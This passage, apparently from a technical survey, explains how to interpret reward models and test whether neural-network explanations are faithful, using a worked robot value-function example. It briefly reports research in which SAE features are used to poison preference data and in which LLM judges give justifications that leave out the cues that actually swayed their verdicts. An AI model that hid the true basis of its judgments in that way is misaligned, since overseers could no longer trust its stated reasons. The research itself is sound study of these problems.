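A language model told to change one attribute of a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a film review full of typos that begins "It wsa great". They asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant, and it also corrected the spelling. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions could conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, when the corrected spelling may have caused some or all of the rise.

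Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o restores the opening vowel, and the review now begins "It was great", still with correct spelling. It scores −5.6, the same as the version that starts with a consonant, so the vowel has no effect. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ to have the attribute ($w=1$) or lack it ($w=0$). For a response that lacks the attribute, the two rewrites swap roles. Both texts in the comparison have been through GPT-4o, so its habits affect both.

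Reber and colleagues tested this by taking reviews that start with a vowel and adding typos to more and more of their words. The apparent effect of the vowel grew when they compared originals with single rewrites or compared average scores. It stayed near 0 when they used the double rewrite.

They prove that the side effects cancel on average under two assumptions: the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add to the score separately from the attribute. The robot's formula for delivering would break the second assumption, because its term $4bp$ makes the effect of one input depend on the other. A reward model might similarly penalise typos more in a formal response than in a casual one. Even if both assumptions hold, the two rewrites of a single response can differ by chance, so one $\delta$ is weaker evidence than the average over many responses.

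The correction matters for the well-known complaint that reward models favour long responses. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger effect than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five strong reward models and still found problems with length, as well as flattery and overconfidence. The size of the length bias is therefore unsettled, and an estimate of it is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

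### Scoring every possible word

Both rewriting methods can find only the attributes that somebody thought to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided choosing attributes by testing every response of one token (a word or word fragment). They had ten reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

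The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about 17 in another, so only the rankings are comparable. These differed considerably, even between two models from the same developer. One ranked "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence. The other ranked "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. It also ranked "homosexuals" next to last in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues think such terms may score badly because they appear so often in the rejected examples used for training.

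They also report that the models score common words higher than rare ones, though how common a word is should have nothing to do with human preference. All ten models showed this bias when the prompt asked for the best thing ever. After adjusting for positive words being more common, they found it in only two models for that prompt, but in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The bias is probably real, but its strength depends on the prompt.

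The search covers every one-word answer and its results are quick to read, but people rarely use reward models to score one-word answers. It also shows what a model prefers but not why. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), traces some of the differences between reward models to the language models they are built on. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

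### Features inside the model

Another approach looks at the numbers inside the network. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activations $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Only a few of the weights $f_i$ are above 0 for any one text. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a numbered list.

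*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. It therefore explains the new model, not an existing one. *SAFER* (2025) analyses the activations of an existing reward model. It looks for features whose activity differs sharply between chosen and rejected responses, and keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. *SAFER* then uses these features to poison preference data and to clean it. This tests whether the features relate to safety, but it doesn't show how much any feature contributed to a particular score.

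A feature may separate good responses from bad ones by something incidental to their quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, sorted a language model's reasoning attempts into two groups by the reward they earned and trained an autoencoder on the activations. The features separated the groups well, but mostly by whether the text had the form of a finished solution. The activations came from the model that wrote the solutions, but the same confusion could arise in a reward model.

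Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence of what determines a score than finding features that vary with it. Fein and colleagues found that a simple internal adjustment reduced some biases, but not others, without making the scores worse overall.

### RewardExplainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses rewriting, but replaces the list of attributes with a language model that proposes its own explanations. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer generates *mechanisms*, short descriptions of something the higher-scoring response does, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

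Each mechanism then faces a test in both directions. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scoring response $y^H$, changing as little else as it can. The mechanism $m$ passes if

$$r(x, y^L_{+m}) > r(x, y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x, y^H_{-m}) < r(x, y^H)$$

For a prompt asking why cattle can fly, putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both results are consistent with the proposed mechanism, in which the reward model favors responses that open with a direct answer.

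He and colleagues use the results to train the explainer. It first learns to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then proposes several mechanisms for each of about 4,000 pairs. Further training makes it more likely to produce the mechanisms that passed the two-way test and less likely to produce the ones that failed. Once trained, it can explain a new pair without any rewriting.

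The evaluation used 300 new pairs with three mechanisms each. The table gives the share that passed in both directions for three target reward models. The ranges cover explainers built on three language models.

| Target reward model | Attributes from a set list | GPT-4o | Trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
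| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Training on the test results helped. On FsfairX, the best explainer passed 32 percent of the time after imitating GPT-4o and 48 percent after this further training. Repeating the training with three random seeds on RM-Mistral-7B changed the pass rate by less than 2 percentage points.

The comparison with the set list is not entirely fair, because Jiang and colleagues' method tries all 15 attributes and reports which ones matter. In this comparison, GPT-4o guessed three of the attributes in advance, so the 19 to 23 percent depends on those guesses as much as on the method.

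Even the best explainer was wrong more often than right, although the tests are lenient and count any change in the expected direction, however small. If every rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests. A user should therefore treat an untested mechanism as a hypothesis and run both tests on it.

The failures weren't obvious from reading the mechanisms. He and colleagues also gave a language model each mechanism without the scores and asked which response the mechanism favoured. For the trained explainers, the answer matched the reward model's preference 82 to 92 percent of the time. So many mechanisms described a real difference between the responses, but that difference failed to move the score in at least one of the two tests.

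Testing in both directions guards against some side effects of rewriting. If the rewriting model improved every text, scores would rise after removals too, and the mechanism would fail the test. But other side effects can go undetected. In one example, the mechanism was that the response invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. The rewrite added this invitation to the worse response in place of an irrelevant question about waves on the Moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, but part of the gain may have come from removing the irrelevant question. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

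### Finding and reducing biases

These explanations are most useful for finding things that a reward model shouldn't reward. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the task is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, and the correct answer is $v = -1$. RM-Mistral-7B gave a score of 2.4 to a bare "$v = 4$" and 4.8 to a response that reached $v = 24$ through mistaken steps. The explainer's hypothesis was that the model rewarded the step-by-step presentation, even though the steps were wrong. Removing the steps lowered the score by 3.6 points, which supported the hypothesis.

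To find such cases systematically, He and colleagues took 50 pairs for each target model and kept mechanisms that met two conditions. The reward model had to disagree with the human preference, and the mechanism had to pass in both directions. For RM-Mistral-7B this led to six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
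- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

They then added each bias to responses that people had rejected and checked that the preferred response was still better. They trained the reward model further on these pairs mixed with ordinary ones, and gave a control model the same amount of ordinary data. Each cell below gives the scores of the original model, the control and the targeted version.

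| Target reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge. More than half of each gain on RewardHackBench also appeared in the control, so that part came from extra training in general. JudgeBiasBench gives better evidence for the targeted data, which beat the control by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. Skywork, the strongest model to begin with, hardly changed. JudgeBench scores fell slightly for two of the three models, by 1.3 and 0.4 points.

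The control shows that targeted data can do more than ordinary data. It doesn't show that RewardExplainer was needed to find the targets. A list of biases written by a person might have worked as well, since padding and overconfidence were already widely suspected.

### Written reasons

Some models give an explanation along with their score. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses before naming the better one, and general-purpose language models often do the same when developers use them as judges. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the reasons that such judges give, and the results were mostly unfavourable.

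*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that labelled responses with details such as a date (1950 or 2025) or a type of author (human or machine). Swapping the labels shifted the verdicts in favour of responses labelled as recent or human-written, but the judges' justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar pattern across more types of cue, with especially large shifts on creative writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines whether the explanations stay stable when cues about length and confidence change but the texts do not.

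*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model received, so omitting a cue doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. A short justification has to leave something out. But if the label changed the verdict and the justification discusses only style and accuracy, it omits a fact the reader needs to predict the next verdict.

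Much of the 2026 work on generative reward models examines whether the reasons they give for their verdicts are sound. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports that these models can reach accurate verdicts with flawed reasons and then perform poorly when they supply the reward for training. It describes methods that compare a model's reasons with reasons written by people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of how training on reasons as well as verdicts can improve a model's critiques. Before this training, the model's critique of a response pointed to a spelling error. Afterward, it pointed out that the response broke off before a required section.

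The second critique is better, but its agreement with human reasons does not show that it is faithful, because a model could learn to write the reasons a person would give while its verdict still depended on length. The two-way test from He and colleagues would check this more directly by restoring the missing section, or cutting it from the other response, and recording whether the verdict changed.

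## How well do explanations describe the model?

A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model computes. A large neural network, unlike the robot, has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanations indirectly by damaging the network, changing the situation or removing inputs, and recording what happens. Other researchers have proved that some kinds of explanation are limited in what they can reveal, even when calculated perfectly.

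### Randomising the network

An explanation of a network's output should change if the network loses everything it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea for image classifiers.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the saliency maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while keeping the learned weights in the rest.

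The second test shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 5 may carry the label 2. The network in this test memorised the shuffled labels, with more than 95 percent accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

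Adebayo and colleagues compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Ordinary gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to 0 on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

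With integrated gradients, the signed attributions lost their correlation with the original ones almost as soon as randomisation began, but the shape of the object, a bird in one example, stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised. The shape persists because the method multiplies each average slope by the distance between the input and its reference. If the robot's path is blocked and the reference is $(0,0)$, the path is at its reference value, so its attribution is 0 whatever weights the formula contains. If the reference is a black image, every black pixel likewise gets 0, so a white digit on a black background shows up clearly even if the network is random. The attributions do depend on the model, but someone judging the map by eye could fail to notice that the network had learned nothing useful.

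*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods that don't modify the gradients did respond to randomisation. It also suggests that the outcome depends partly on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

The tests are still in use. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both in its review of evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first to a newer type of image network. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it can show that a method's output doesn't depend on the model, but not that the method describes the model correctly. A method that swapped the robot's attributions, giving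 4 to the battery and 6 to the path, would also pass, since both numbers change when the weights do.

Neither test is limited to images. A developer could randomise a value network's weights, or train it on shuffled returns, and check whether the attributions change.

### Changing the game

Saliency maps of game-playing agents usually come with claims about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could refute the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

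Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that let researchers move objects in the game itself instead of editing pixels on the screen. They trained one agent for each of two games.

The first story is a popular interpretation of Breakout agents, that they learn to aim at tunnels. The tunnel also stood out in the value map that Greydanus and colleagues made. If agents do learn to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay prominent in the map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel stood out less after a shift to the left and more after a shift to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response evidently depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

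The second story came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score by resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each alteration affected how much reward the agent earned over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score's prominence in the maps hardly changed. Across alterations and runs, changes in prominence correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27.

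The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or how much harm changing it would do.

In the third case, enemies seemed to become more prominent as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between prominence and distance, but in ordinary play the correlation was statistically significant for two of the five enemies. One was more prominent when it was near (−0.28) and the other when it was far away (0.12). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, every correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. This second result is better evidence, because in ordinary play many other things may change along with an enemy's distance.

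Two agents and three stories are too few to show how often such claims are wrong, but the experiments show that a map can correctly identify something the network responds to and its reader can still be wrong about why. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment, much as the two-way test does for reward models.

### Deleting inputs

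Few developers have a simulator in which they can change the environment. An easier test is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If the ranking is faithful, deleting those inputs should usually change the output more than deleting others. Suppose we delete an input by setting it to 0. Deleting the robot's battery reading lowers the estimate from 10 to 2, and deleting the path reading lowers it to 4, so an explanation that ranks the battery first passes the test.

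The main flaw of explanations that alter the inputs is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Frye and colleagues saw this flaw in the marginal payoff. Atrey and colleagues make the same point about saliency methods that blur or mask part of a game screen, since such a screen would never appear in the game and the network's output for it may mean little.

The robot makes the consequence easy to see. Suppose again that only two situations ever occur, a flat battery with a blocked path and a full battery with a clear one. Training fixes the estimates at 0 and 10 for these two cases but leaves the other two combinations open. Here are two networks that training could equally well produce:

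| Situation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs intact | 10 | 10 |
| Battery deleted | 2 | 9 |
| Path deleted | 4 | 3 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 |

The deletion test ranks the battery first for network A and the path first for network B, yet the two networks give the same estimate in every situation the robot meets. The test correctly describes what each network does with strange inputs, but it provides little information about the estimates anyone will use.

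The test also favours methods that resemble it. For example, occlusion's ranking always matches the ranking from a test that deletes one input at a time using the same replacement value, because both do the same calculation.

One remedy is to let the model learn from incomplete inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes Remove and Retrain, a method by Hooker and colleagues that retrains the model without the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much performance drops. The retrained model is used to inputs with missing features, but it is no longer the model that the explanation was about. In the two-situation world, a robot retrained without its battery reading could still estimate perfectly from the path, because the two always agree. The test would suggest that the battery didn't matter, although the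 original formula uses it.

Krishna and colleagues add that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model and so can't retrain it. Retraining an agent may also change its policy, which would change the expected returns that the value network is supposed to predict.

### When methods disagree

Many users run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the attributions themselves were not comparable between methods, so they checked whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

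Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods on several kinds of data.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal records with 7 features (COMPAS) | For 10 of 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated on several individual cases |
| News articles | For most pairs, fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words had the same rank |
| Photographs divided into regions | LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
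| Photographs as single pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. On the criminal records, it agreed closely with the plain gradient. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Neither SmoothGrad nor the plain gradient agreed with either of these two methods.

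This pattern suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output changes, while the other two also depend on how far an input is from its reference. If the robot's reference is a full battery and a blocked path, integrated gradients gives the battery 0 and the path 6, while the gradient is still 8 for the battery and 6 for the path. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, and both are correct. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't prove that any method has failed, but a user who doesn't know what each one measures has no good way to choose between them.

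The second part of the study suggests that many users are in that position. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When explanations conflicted, participants chose Kernel SHAP most often, 67 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the gradient multiplied by the input.

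About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding faults, because if a network relies on something it shouldn't, a faithful explanation will look wrong.

The paper's headline result is that 86 percent of responses (12 of 14 people, all of whom had met the problem at work) showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Seven people had personal rules, five had no answer, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group is too small to establish how common the practice is, but the variety of the rules supports the view that no accepted procedure existed in 2022.

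*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the aims of training, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This helps users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Training this way also produces a new model, so it can't help with one already in use.

Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable even if everyone uses the same method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. In the two-situation world, the formulas $10b$ and $10p$ fit the data equally well, and training could produce either. A faithful ranking puts the battery first for one and the path first for the other, so it isn't stable across training runs. A tie would be stable but incomplete, because it leaves the two features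 unranked.

The proof is short, and a proof-checking program has verified it. It requires little more than the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. How much the result matters in practice depends on whether the explanation needs to be stable. An engineer debugging one particular network doesn't need stability, but someone using the explanation to learn which feature matters in the world does.

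An interested provider can also manipulate explanations, but the theoretical limits below apply even when everyone is honest and every calculation is exact.

### Models that attributions cannot tell apart

The robot's battery has an attribution of 6, measured from a flat battery and a blocked path. A natural conclusion is that more charge means a higher estimate. Now consider a second robot whose estimate for delivering is

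$$Q_2(b,p) = 4b + 2p + 4bp + 20b(1-b)$$

The new term is 0 when the battery is empty or full, so the estimates at all four corners are unchanged and the Shapley values are still $(6, 4)$. The integrated gradients are also still $(6, 4)$, because the new term rises and falls by equal amounts along the line. But when the path is clear, dropping from full charge to 90 percent raises the second robot's estimate by 1 point, to 11, whereas it lowers the first robot's estimate by 0.8.

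Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which here means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

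Suppose an operator must decide, from the attributions alone, whether a model's estimate rises or falls as the battery charges. By the theorem, the operator's chance of recognising the hardest rising model and their chance of recognising the hardest falling model can't add up to more than 1, which is the total they would get by flipping a coin, with one half for each.

The proof works much like the second robot example. It starts with any behaviour near the case in question, then adjusts the model farther away, where the reference lies, until the attribution reaches whatever number is wanted. A flexible model class contains a function with both the chosen behaviour and the chosen attribution, so we can infer nothing about the behaviour from the attribution. ReLU networks are flexible in this way because, if large enough, they can reproduce any function made of joined linear pieces.

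Training may not produce models as awkward as the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to this objection. First, they study the simple family of functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For certain references, a quarter to a half of these functions get an attribution at $x = 1$ with the opposite sign to their slope.

Second, they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 cases per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but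 not others, and no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

None of these networks estimated values, and the ones for tabular data were small. Still, the experiments are a fairly good answer to the worst-case objection, because the researchers trained the networks in the usual way on ordinary data.

Even when attributions are correct, it is a mistake to predict the effect of a change from them, as in the earlier half-charge example. Bilodeau and colleagues describe researchers who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a clinical trial's results.

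For questions of this kind, they recommend running the model on the changed inputs. Suppose an operator suspects that the shade of the corridor's walls, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects the robot's estimate at some point. If the estimate can't change faster than $L$ points per unit, a bump of height $\varepsilon$ that rises and falls within the scale must be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. The chance of finding it with $n$ random tests over a range of width $\delta$ is then at least

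$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 10$ and $\delta = 1$, a bump of half a point covers at least a tenth of the scale, so 22 tests find it about 90 percent of the time. The tests give no false alarms, because an estimate that doesn't depend on the shade doesn't change when the shade does.

The number of model runs needed for direct testing grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. In an example by Bilodeau and colleagues with ten inputs, reaching 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs. Direct testing is therefore best suited to a specific question about a few inputs.

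### When an explanation is informative

A gradient distinguishes the first two robots easily. The slope with respect to charge is 8 for the first and −12 for the second. But a third robot defeats the gradient:

$$Q_3(b,p) = 4b + 2p + 4bp - 500(1-b)^2$$

At full charge with a clear path, the new term and its slope are both 0, so the estimate is still 10 and the gradient is still $(8, 6)$. At 90 percent charge, the new term subtracts 5 points, so the estimate is 4.2 instead of 9.2. Waiting is worth 8.4 there, so the original robot would deliver and this one would wait. An operator who saw only the estimate and its gradient at full charge couldn't tell which robot they had.

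The notion of an informative explanation that Günther and colleagues introduced covers such failures. Before receiving an explanation, a user knows that the model $f$ belongs to some set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and knows its output for the case $x_0$. The functions still possible are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation:

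$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a set can fit random noise:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

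Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random cases, and a coin toss sets each $\sigma_i$ to +1 or −1. The $\sup$ is the best fit to these tosses that any function in the set can achieve. If, for almost every pattern of coin tosses, the set contains a function that fits it, knowing that the model belongs to the set does little to help predict its other outputs.

This standard is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that only repeated the estimate of 10 would be perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no functions.

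A gradient is as informative as possible if the model is known to be linear. The robot's estimate for waiting is 9 with a gradient of $(6, 2)$, and $1 + 6b + 2p$ is the only linear formula that fits. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient still rules out many functions but doesn't reduce the complexity. We could take any function that fits the coin tosses and bend it within a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it the required slope. The random cases would almost certainly fall outside that region, so the function would fit them exactly as well as before.

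The results for the main types of explanation are:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose slopes are limited and change gradually, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with the marginal payoff | any decision tree | a decision tree of limited depth |
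| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | any continuous or differentiable function, or any decision tree | a decision tree of limited depth, or a function with a limited rate of change if the user also learns its output at the counterfactual |

SHAP fails even though it runs the model on cases far from $x_0$, because the Shapley values at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit all the random cases in compartments so small that they contain no such case. The rest of the tree can then produce the required Shapley values. SHAP fails even for sums of separate deep trees, one for each feature, although it recovers each feature's contribution to the output at $x_0$ exactly. For example, the contribution of the battery's function at full charge doesn't determine its contribution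 at other charges. Perfectly correlated features can also make marginal SHAP uninformative, because its values then depend on estimates for situations that never occur.

How much a counterfactual tells us about the model depends on what it guarantees. Both the original and the third robot would have waited at 49 percent charge, but the third would already wait at 95 percent. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest, no smaller change would alter the decision. For the original robot, the nearest change to the two inputs has a straight-line length of about 0.24, so the robot would deliver in every situation closer than that. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with this guarantee is informative even if the model could be any continuous function or any decision tree. Practical search programs, however, usually return some nearby point without guaranteeing that nothing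 closer exists.

One objection is that a local explanation is meant to explain one output, not to identify the model. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their results ought to reveal something about that behaviour. The objection still has some force, because the slope of 8 correctly describes how fast the estimate changes at full charge, whether or not it is informative in their sense. But an operator rarely cares about the slope at a single point. The operator needs the estimate at 90 percent charge, and the gradient alone does not constrain it.

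Günther and colleagues argue that even a large collection of uninformative explanations is uninformative. The missing information has to come from a richer explanation or from knowledge about the model.

### Smooth models and certified explanations

For gradients, the most useful extra knowledge is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for any case $x$,

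$$\big|Q(x) - Q(x_0) - \nabla Q(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

The left side is the error from treating the model as a straight line. For the original robot, $\beta$ is 4, so the gradient's prediction of 9.2 at 90 percent charge is off by at most 0.02. The third robot needs a $\beta$ of about 1,000. The gradient again predicts 9.2, but the error may be as large as 5 points, so the estimate could be anywhere from 4.2 to 14.2. The model's actual estimate is at the bottom of that range.

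Both limits make the gradient informative by Günther and colleagues' definition, but only the first helps an operator much. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation contains, so their results show when an explanation gives no information of this kind, but not when it gives enough.

A developer who can't guarantee that a model is smooth everywhere may still be able to certify one explanation for nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a bound $\delta$ such that the explanation changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within that radius. For the original robot, the gradient $(8, 6)$ with $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 4$ supports the same prediction at 90 percent charge, even if the model's behavior farther away is unknown. The third robot's explanation changes too quickly to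 be certified with the same $r$ and $\delta$.

Direct testing also requires such knowledge when the question covers a range of inputs. A single run at 90 percent charge gives the third robot's estimate of 4.2 without any assumptions. But if the operator wants to know about every charge between 90 and 100 percent, any finite number of runs can miss a narrow spike. The formula for detecting a bump works only because $L$, which limits the model's rate of change, also limits how narrow the bump can be. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility result for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds for models with a limited rate of change.

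For a deep value network made of ReLU units, a program can in principle certify how far from an input the gradient stays exact. The network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. The earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two pieces that meet at $x = 1$, so the gradient of 0 at $x = 2$ is exact for every input less than 1 unit away. A program can do the same calculation for a larger network by finding the nearest input at which a unit switches on or off. In a large network, though, the distance to that input may be far too small to cover any change an operator cares about. The gradient can also jump where two pieces meet, so the theorem about smooth functions, which requires the slope to change gradually, doesn't apply.

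A developer could also train the network to be smooth. Günther and colleagues cite research on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so depth alone doesn't prevent smoothness. That research doesn't show whether a deep value network can also be both smooth and accurate.

Value functions may be harder in this respect because expected returns can change abruptly. If a robot can just get back to its charger with 20 percent of its battery but is stranded with 19 percent, the correct value falls sharply between the two. A network smooth enough for a useful certificate would have to be wrong on at least one side of the drop, where an operator most needs an accurate estimate.

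## What must be true before a value estimate supports an action?

Suppose an operator has perfectly faithful explanations of the robot's two estimates, 10 for delivering and 9 for waiting. If the network overestimates delivery by 2 points, the true values are 8 and 9, and the robot should wait. This error doesn't change any explanation of the 10, because the explanations describe the formula, which is the same whether or not its output is right. The Shapley values are still (6, 4), the gradient is still (8, 6), and the robot would still switch to waiting below half charge.

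The explanation divides the estimate's error between the inputs. If the true value of delivering is $4b + 2p + 2bp$, an accurate formula would give attributions of (5, 3). The attributions of (6, 4) therefore include one surplus point for each input, and nothing in the explanation distinguishes those points from the rest.

Before the estimate supports delivering, four premises have to hold:

| Premise | Evidence for it | What a post-hoc explanation can add |
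|---|---|---|
| The estimate is accurate in this state | Returns from similar cases that played no part in training or in choosing the action | Grounds for suspicion, if the estimate depends on a faulty or irrelevant input |
| The comparison covers the real alternatives | A list of the available actions, with a sound estimate for each | Reasons for a lead over an option that the model already covers |
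| The agent will later follow the policy that the estimate assumes | Records of what happens after the action in practice | The later events and rewards on which the estimate depends |
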